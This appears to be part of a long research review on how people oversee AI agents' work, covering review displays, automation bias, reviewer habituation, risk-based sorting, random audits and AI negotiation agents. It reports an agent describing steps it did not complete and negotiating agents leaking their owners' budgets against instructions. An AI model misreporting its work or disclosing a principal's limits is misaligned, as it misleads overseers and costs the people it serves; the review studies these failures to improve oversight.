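The facts on these screens were always correct. In practice, monitoring software would supply them, and in a separate test that software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and had too little evidence to classify six. Reviewers of other agents may have to rely on the agent's own description of its steps, which can be wrong too.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a written account of its steps beside screenshots.

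In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and followed its progress. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, the agent wrote that it had added three items to a food order. The browser showed only two, but the participant read the text and believed it.

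The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was always available. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

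Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to highlighted passages and screenshots in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with a standard one, with about five minutes per result. Half the results were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two judgments in 48. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with either display. The new display's small advantage came entirely from the correct results. Participants accepted all 24 of these with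 the new display and 22 with the standard one.

Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. But those who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the standard one). Both differences are rough estimates because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the time difference includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

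The checklist may have failed to improve error detection because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the invoice scenario, by contrast, the log came from a record the agent could not alter, and it contained both the user's restriction and the step that broke it. Participants could also search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in error detection between the displays.

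Participants also struggled to judge whether the agent had looked in all the right places. "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," one said. The director has the same difficulty noticing an omitted clause.

### Full documents, extracts and explanations

Reading a whole document takes time, so many AI products offer something shorter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence by asking 162 online workers to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as closest to the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

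| Evidence | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | 25.4 seconds |

The share of wrong answers caught follows from the acceptance and accuracy rates. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

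accuracy − acceptance = 0.6 × (share of wrong answers caught) − 0.3

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the AI's explanation were clearly worse at catching wrong answers. They accepted about 98% of the correct answers, which offset the errors they missed.

The explanations were unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The model sometimes pointed out an error anyway. By contrast, the explanations in *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 fact-checking experiment, extracted relevant evidence and showed how it supported the AI's verdict. People who read them were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people who got no explanation. But the paper warns that quotations taken out of context could be very persuasive, especially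 when the source is long.

Reviewers seem to catch more of an AI's errors when they see only its evidence than when they also see its reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance on the sentences their AI fact-checker was least sure about. When the fact-checker was right, workers who saw only its search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and unaided workers scored 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong.

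Showing reviewers several possible answers does not solve the problem of missed errors either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the model's top two answers did 17.4 points better on items the model got right, but 5.3 points better on items it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

Short extracts have a different weakness, which is that they can expose a misstatement but leave an omission hidden. In the wildlife study, people checking complex answers, such as an article's main finding, were most accurate with the full article, although its lead over the three paragraphs could be due to chance. The search program chose those paragraphs for their similarity to the AI's answer. If the AI claimed that the supplier's price is below market, a similar program might return the market survey but not the indexation clause.

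Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who appeared not to have used the evidence. Their results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, which Skitka's participants often failed to do.

### Making reviewers commit to a view first

If people rely too much on an AI's verdict, one remedy is to make them reach their own first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance by making reviewers think about the case before going on. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

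A medical trial shows in more detail how the method can fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They all had the underlying data, since they could replay the recordings and see visual displays of them.

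The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The rest gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

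Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw it first. Based on the reported spread of scores, this 12.5-point gap has a margin of about 14 points either way, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. There was also no sign of the benefit that the researchers predicted when they registered the trial.

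The people who answered before seeing the AI's advice could still judge the sounds, as their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. After seeing advice that was always wrong, they changed enough correct answers to lower their accuracy. Their confidence in their own judgment had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

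The kind of evidence may explain part of this. A faint heart murmur is hard to be certain about, and participants rated their own skill at three out of five on average. Replaying the recording could not prove the AI wrong. The indexation clause is clearer. Once the director has read that the price rises with a published index, she needs little confidence in herself to reject a summary that lists the price as fixed. A first judgment is probably most useful when the reviewer can then settle a disagreement by looking something up.

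The trial exaggerates how suddenly most systems would fail. It also kept the blocks in the same order, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the results, because the accuracy of the first answers stayed steady. The trial found no effect of professional experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors, so it could easily have missed an effect.

Jain and colleagues found clearer signs that skill matters. As their pool of workers gained practice, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences the AI was least sure about, practised workers who saw its full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help. A better reviewer makes fewer errors for the AI to correct and has more correct judgments that it could overturn.

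Other forms of cognitive forcing direct attention to weak points in the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort, although participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. Combining the two exercises may have been counterproductive.

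Having to list what the recommendation assumes about the price over three years gives the director a reason to check the contract for an indexation clause that the draft may have omitted. She has no new reason to open the contract if she only records, before reading the draft, that the supplier's offer looks good.

### What happens after many reviews

Participants in these experiments worked for a few hours at most, but approvers may use the same system for months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The underlying data were always available to these reviewers, because they could read the code changes themselves.

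Across ten groups of reviews ordered by the reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals rose less between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's own history, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

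Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which repeated good experiences lead people to reflexively inspect less. The main alternative is that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. They argue that people with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as carefully. Instead, comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

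That argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers often comment to ask for changes, so they will write fewer comments if they find fewer faults, even if they read every line. They may also check less because their trust is justified, as they do in Lijo's model when drafts improve. The agents may well have improved, since their developers updated all four of the main ones during 2025, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality.

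The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of the reviewers in that analysis, and with the date for 46%. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate. Workload is another possible cause, because the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could reflect a growing backlog. Even in the most experienced group, more than half the reviews ended without approval, so most reviewers were not rubber-stamping.

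In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use AI agents said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Their accounts are direct evidence of why they checked less, but a quick permission prompt is easier to approve by habit than a code change.

Reviewers may check less because the drafts have improved, or they may do so out of habit. Counting the errors found after approval would help more than counting approvals or comments to show which explanation is right. Lijo reasons that the number of these errors should stay about the same if reviewers check less because the drafts are better, and rise if they check less out of habit.

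### The experiment that would settle the matter

A company could test this by having purchasing staff review AI-drafted recommendations on old contracts for several months, with errors planted in a known share of the drafts. The error rate would stay at 5% for half the staff and fall to 1% midway for the rest. After each batch, everyone would learn which drafts had been wrong. If only the group whose error rate fell checked less, their trust would be justified. If both groups reduced their checking equally, habituation would be the better explanation.

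Within each half, the company would randomly assign people to see the summary alone, with the whole contract file, or with clauses selected by a system that had not seen the draft. The planted errors would include false statements, missing qualifications and omitted clauses, and the researchers would count each kind separately. Some selections should also be wrong or incomplete, because Hossain and colleagues want to know whether reviewers can catch such faults.

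To measure habituation, the trial also needs people with different histories of using algorithmic help. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 studies of randomised trials of algorithmic help dealt with repeated use. Some trials randomise whether a person gets help in each case. Help with earlier cases can then affect how that person handles later ones, which biases the comparison.

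In Wang and Baiocchi's design, some people always get help, others never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. For the purchasing staff, the help would be the AI-drafted recommendation. The researchers could then calculate two effects at any point in the trial:

immediate effect = (result for people getting help for the first time) − (result for people who have never had help)

habituation effect = (result for people who have had help all along) − (result for people getting help for the first time)

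Suppose that after 200 contracts, staff who have never seen an AI draft find 80% of the costly clauses, those seeing their first draft find 75%, and those who have used drafts throughout find 60%. The immediate effect is −5 percentage points and the habituation effect is −15. Taking the draft away from some of the experienced users would show whether they had lost skill. If they found only 70% of the clauses on their own, the loss would be 10 points relative to staff who had never used drafts. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm does not change during the trial, so these comparisons should use the staff whose error rate stays at 5%.

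This would be a large experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of errors caught would require about 150 drafts with errors in each group. If half the drafts contained an error, as in the approval-screen study, each group would need 300 drafts. At a 5% error rate, each would need about 3,000, or 100 for each of 30 reviewers, plus more to allow for differences between reviewers. Using short contracts would keep the cost down. Making half of them faulty would reduce the number needed, but reviewers who expect an error in every second draft have little chance to become complacent.

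## Whether the cases that need deep review can be picked out in advance

The director's company should spend 4.6 hours checking a recommendation for a large contract. If it spent that long on each of its 2,000 small orders, the work would keep four or five people busy all year. The company therefore has to choose which recommendations to review deeply before anyone has looked at them closely. This works only if the costly errors are concentrated in the recommendations it picks.

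### Signs that a draft may be wrong

A contract's value and exit terms don't show how likely the AI's recommendation is to be wrong. Novelty is probably a better clue, because nobody knows how well the AI handles an unfamiliar kind of contract. But somebody has to notice that the contract is unfamiliar, and a summary that omits an unusual clause makes the contract look routine.

An AI system's confidence is more directly related to error. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the 15% of sentences that the AI fact-checker was least sure about contained about 47% of its mistakes. That is much more than a random 15% would contain, but more than half of the mistakes were in the other sentences.

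Another option is to run two models and review the cases where they disagree. But this misses cases where both make the same mistake, and Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped heavily in Shi and colleagues' tests.

### A risk score in breast screening

The best test of sorting cases in advance comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on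 marks that highlighted suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. Examinations that the AI could not score went to standard double reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10, so radiologists made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 made without the AI.

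The single readings could still have missed cancers, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but the true rates could be equal. Screening with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading detected 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

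Lång and colleagues' results for the first 80,000 women show how well the score sorted examinations in the AI group:

| AI score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76.2% | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7.2% | two | 208 | 72.3 |

The top score therefore picked out 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. It did much worse on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Some interval cancers probably grew after the screening, so no score could have caught them. But Lång and colleagues cite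 earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

MASAI also tested more than sorting, because radiologists in the AI group had the AI's scores and marks to help them. That help is probably a better explanation for the extra cancers detected than the removal of a second reader. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång said her team is now running the AI on the control group's examinations to compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk images.

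The result applies only partly to business decisions. Even in the lowest tier, a radiologist looked at the actual images, so MASAI supports dropping a second deep review but not replacing the only one with a glance at a summary. The developers had also trained and tested the AI on more than 200,000 examinations, and a missed cancer is often discovered within two years. The director's company has no comparable collection of contracts with known errors.

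Suppose it could nevertheless sort contracts equally well, with 85% of the errors in the top 7%. If 5% of all drafts contained an error, about 0.8% of lower-tier drafts would contain one. If an error costs $400,000, that rate is far above break-even, and by Lijo's formula the director should spend about 2.8 hours on each lower-tier contract.

### What full checking changed in clinical trials

In drug trials, monitors have long compared all the data that hospitals submit with patients' medical records, a process called source data verification. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, examined 1,168 trials and found that this checking corrected a median of 1.1% of the data. All methods of correction together changed 3.7%. The analysis came from TransCelerate, a group of drug companies that pay for such checks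 and would save money by reducing them.

I-SPY COVID, a US trial of 11 treatments for severe COVID-19, allowed a more direct test. It ran without source checks because monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic. After the treatments had been tested, a federal funder asked for the checks. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff checked 340,532 data fields from 333 of the 1,111 patients and changed 0.36% of the fields. The changes moved nine patients' recovery dates by a median of two days. The checks also found two unrecorded adverse events, a mild heart attack and a serious gastrointestinal bleed, but reviewers attributed neither to a trial drug. No conclusion about any drug changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per correction.

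The trial team had worked hard to get the data right the first time, with a short daily checklist and, at some hospitals, automatic transfer of laboratory results. They were also looking for large benefits, which a few wrong dates were unlikely to create or hide. The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, so a random sample might have had a different error rate.

In the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to either full checking or a risk-based alternative. In intermediate-risk trials, risk-based monitors visited each site after its first one or two patients. They then checked key data for at least half the patients at sites with noticeable problems and at least a fifth at other sites. They also checked one randomly sampled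 patient's data in full to look for systematic errors. Full checking took 2.7 times as long on site, but independent auditors found no clear difference in the share of patients with a serious breach of trial standards.

That share was 62% across the two groups, so the lighter method did about as well as the heavy one, but both left many problems in place. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that overcomplicated trial rules caused some of the breaches, which no amount of monitoring could fix. They excluded high-risk trials because their risk-based method would have required almost full checking of them.

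A low correction rate doesn't prove that the data were accurate. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of how many errors source checking catches. Sheetz and colleagues describe one trial in which monitors checked all the data and still missed four patients who should not have been enrolled.

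The savings may not carry over to the supplier's contract either. In a trial with hundreds of patients, random copying errors tend to cancel out, but the cost of a contract can depend on a single clause. If a recommendation depended on 50 separate facts and each had a 0.36% chance of being wrong, about one recommendation in six would contain an error. The company could more easily adapt the practice of visiting after the first patients, by deeply reviewing the first few drafts from any new model, template or data source before deciding how closely to check the rest.

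### Choosing which parts of a case to check

A company can also sort the parts of a recommendation instead of whole recommendations. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) assume that an AI system rates every part of a case and a person has time to judge only a few. They want to choose the parts where a human judgement would most improve a prediction of the final decision.

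Their method starts from past cases that both people and the AI rated in full. For each part, it estimates how much of the human rating could have been predicted from the AI's ratings and sets that amount aside. An AI that is always two points too generous causes no difficulty, because the company can subtract two. What remains is the leftover, the portion of the human judgement that the AI's ratings don't predict. In the simplest version, with a linear model and one part at a time, the value of asking a person is

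value = (effect of the leftover on the final decision)² × (variance of the leftover)

The director's contract might have these invented figures:

| Part of the contract | Effect on the overall rating, per point | Variance of the leftover | Value of asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pricing terms | 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Delivery schedule | 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 |

Price matters most to the decision, but the AI already rates it much as a person would. The AI is least reliable on the delivery schedule, which hardly affects the decision. The director should spend her time on the pricing terms, including the indexation clause.

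Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score out of 10 that reviewers gave each paper. They used three inexpensive AI models. One of them, GPT-5-mini, missed the average score by about 1.87 points when asked for it directly, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected.

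A statistical model that used only GPT-5-mini's ratings of the ten aspects reduced the error to about 0.70 points. Human judgements on all ten aspects gave an error of 0.481. Human judgements on just three aspects, combined with GPT-5-mini's ratings, did as well, at 0.475. When the other two AI models supplied the ratings instead, the error was within 0.013 points of 0.481.

Simpler rules for choosing which aspects a person should judge did worse than the method. When a person could judge two aspects, choosing those where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with people added 0.08 to 0.14 points of error. Choosing by importance alone was significantly worse than picking at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. But the method selected the rigour of the claims, originality and significance for every paper. A fixed list of those three aspects worked equally well, and rules that adapted to each paper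 did slightly worse.

The test probably overstates how well the method works, because a language model extracted the human judgements from the same reviews that supplied the scores to be predicted. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. The original reviewers were also supposed to judge the whole paper, and someone who reads only one section may judge it less well. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the method saves time, since reading the paper takes about as long however many aspects a reviewer rates.

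The director's company signs too few large contracts to estimate such figures reliably. It could still use a fixed list and have a person read the pricing terms of every contract, regardless of what is in the summary.

### Errors that sorting can hide

A sorting rule can easily miss rare problems. Tan and colleagues' method never selected ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, which left almost no variation to learn from. They recommend that people always judge such subjects, and found that including ethics added one question and barely changed accuracy. In MASAI, radiologists using the AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference in lobular cancers could be due to chance.

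A reassuring label can also make the reviewer less careful. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores partly to reduce false alarms on low-risk images, and the overall results did not suffer. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer or made a wrong suggestion. If the AI is confidently wrong about a contract, the company may assign the contract to a less thorough reviewer, who may also be less suspicious because of the AI's confidence.

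People can also shape a case to avoid scrutiny. Tan and colleagues warn of papers written to score well on the aspects that an AI rates, and managers can split purchases to stay below a value threshold. If the company deeply reviews any contract that mentions an index, a supplier can avoid that review by calling the same clause an "annual adjustment". An AI-written summary can have the same effect unintentionally. If the company sorts contracts by their summaries, a summary that omits the indexation clause both hides the problem and sends the contract to the lower tier. Sorting by the contract file avoids relying on the summary, though a program that reads the file may also miss the clause.

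### Random deep audits

Tan and colleagues recommend full reviews of a random share of cases, because nobody can shape a draft to avoid a review that depends on chance. These reviews also supply fresh data for the sorting rule. Suppose the company deeply audits 5% of its lower-tier recommendations, choosing each one at random after the draft is final. If a fault affects every recommendation and an audit always detects it, the chance that it goes undetected through *n* recommendations is 0.95^*n*. The company therefore has a just over 95% chance of finding the fault within 59 recommendations.

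More generally, if *a* is the share of recommendations audited, *f* the share with the fault and *d* the chance that an audit detects it,

chance of finding the fault within *n* decisions = 1 − (1 − *afd*)^*n*

With 5% audits and 2,000 orders a year, the waiting times are:

| Orders with the fault | Chance that an audit detects it | Orders until a 95% chance of discovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
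| All | 100% | 59 | 11 days |
| All | 50% | 119 | 22 days |
| One in 10 | 100% | 598 | 3.6 months |
| One in 10 | 50% | 1,197 | 7 months |
| One in 100 | 100% | 5,990 | 3 years |

The outdated price list adds $200 to every order. It would affect an average of 20 orders before an audit exposed it, at a cost of about $4,000. Left alone, it would cost $400,000 a year. If each audit takes an hour, 100 audits a year cost $20,000.

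Random audits are much less useful for large contracts. At 50 contracts a year, the company takes 14 months to make 59 decisions. If every contract contained a $400,000 error, the company would lose an average of about $8 million by the time it audited one. It therefore has to review every large contract.

The 59 decisions involve only about three audits, and three clean audits are little evidence against a fault that affects one order in ten. The company would need about 1,060 orders to collect the 53 clean audits that would justify skipping checks when an error would cost $4,000.

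The company can audit more heavily where it expects people to avoid scrutiny. If it audits 20% of the orders just below a value threshold and a fault affects all of them, it has a 95% chance of finding the fault within 14 orders. Audits can also test whether the sorting works. If errors are as common in the lower tier as in the top one, the company's signals do not identify faulty drafts, and only the difference in stakes can justify the difference in review.

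## What shallow review costs in high-value negotiations

A purchasing director can find the indexation clause by reading the contract file, but she can't look up whether $40 million was the best price available. That depends on the supplier's reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, which the supplier has good reason to hide.

Suppose the company would pay up to $43 million and the supplier would take as little as $37 million. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and at $40 million each gains $3 million. The indexation clause moves $400,000 of the company's gain to the supplier. The company still gains $2.6 million, so a reviewer who checks only that the total cost is within the company's limit will approve the contract.

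A leak could cost the company more than the clause. If an AI agent did the bargaining and revealed that the company would pay $43 million, the supplier could hold out for that price and take the whole $3 million. The final contract wouldn't show the mistake, though the director might find it in the agent's messages.

The supplier provides much of the evidence. It writes the quotation, describes its own delivery record and often drafts the contract, so an AI system can summarise every document accurately and still give the director the supplier's version of the deal. The supplier may also set a deadline that limits her reading time. If she signs a contract containing an error that favours the supplier, she needs the supplier's consent to correct it.

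### Satisfaction with a worse deal

In December 2025, Anthropic set up an office marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 volunteers each received a $100 budget and told an AI interviewer, in under ten minutes, what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the volunteers, who could not intervene. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

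Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Across the four runs, 161 items sold at least twice, which allowed price comparisons for the same item. Sellers with Opus earned an average of $2.68 more, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were about 12% to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

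People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku run. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

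The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem because people were comparing whole bundles of goods. Somebody could sensibly prefer the Haiku run because it got them an item they liked more. A deal can also be fair and still be worse than one a stronger agent would have made. The limited lesson is that a director's satisfaction with a contract is weak evidence that she didn't overpay. She will see only one version of her negotiation, whereas the employees saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey.

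Tougher instructions did not clearly help either. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay significantly less.

One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. The owner could have stopped the purchase by reading a one-line proposal, but that line would not have told him whether the price was a few dollars too high. Anthropic says that running the market without human approval does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

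### Losses that a formula can catch

Some bad deals are easy to identify because one side loses money on them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. The seller made a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resold it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, which gave them these profits:

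buyer's expected profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity

Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In the main test, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total.

| Models | Contracts that lost money for one side | Share of possible joint profit achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.2% | 91.0% |
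| Mid-tier | 0.6% | 96.4% |
| Flagship | 0.0% | 98.9% |

Two older models that do not reason at length before answering made nearly all of the loss-making contracts. In 79% of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40 units for $2,200. Selling all 40 at $60 each would bring in $2,400, an apparent profit of $200. But demand will fall short of 40 about half the time, and unsold units earn nothing. Expected sales are about 36 units, worth $2,160, so the buyer should expect to lose about $40. A short program using the correct formula would reject this contract every time, and Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for the weaker models.

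However, the check would recover only a small part of the lost value. Loss-making contracts accounted for 12% of the joint profit the agents missed, and failed negotiations for another 24%. The other 63% came from contracts that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms.

A contract that passes the check can also give one side very little. Liang and Xu had flagship models from different companies negotiate 1,440 contracts, and all but three were profitable for both sides. Yet Alibaba's Qwen kept only 21% of the joint profit when selling to Google's Gemini, which kept about 39% when selling to Qwen.

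The agents' instructions made an even larger difference. Each prompt stated how much value both sides would lose with every round of delay. In the matches between companies, buyers took 80.6% of the profit when the seller lost more from delay and 46.1% when the buyer did. A director who reads the final contract but not the agent's instructions could miss the setting that most affected her company's share. Both agents in the experiment knew both sides' figures. A real supplier would probably not disclose its own, so the effect may differ in practice.

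Older models made cruder mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and property. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst at keeping to a budget, with an overall violation rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1. Some buyer agents paid more than the list price, often after a seller asked for their budget. The buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the overpayments show how an agent can give away a reservation price in a conversation that its user never reads.

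### When a reviewer makes the deal worse

A reviewer can also reject or weaken a good proposal. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game where 243 people, in groups of three, traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. The same AI model helped in three ways. As an advisor, it suggested a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Everyone played one game with each kind of help and could choose on every turn whether to use it.

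In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. The table shows how much more the groups with AI achieved, and which kind of help people would choose if they played again.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

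The remaining 21% wanted no AI help. Even the delegate's advantage could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.10 after correction for three comparisons. That advantage was also for the group as a whole, and the estimated gain for individual players was less certain. A purchasing director gains nothing from a larger total if the supplier takes all of the increase.

In the advisor games, players used the AI for 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the offers it suggested. About half of these changes made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. Players with a coach changed their own offer only 30.5% of the time after hearing its comments. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

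The figures from Zhu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that people filtered out much of the value in the AI's suggestions. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help created a joint gain of 3.20 per trade, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29, so the players' changes seem to have reduced the gain only slightly. The gap was wider for offers that people made without AI, at 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. This may be because the better bargainers chose to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate, a possibility the researchers also raise.

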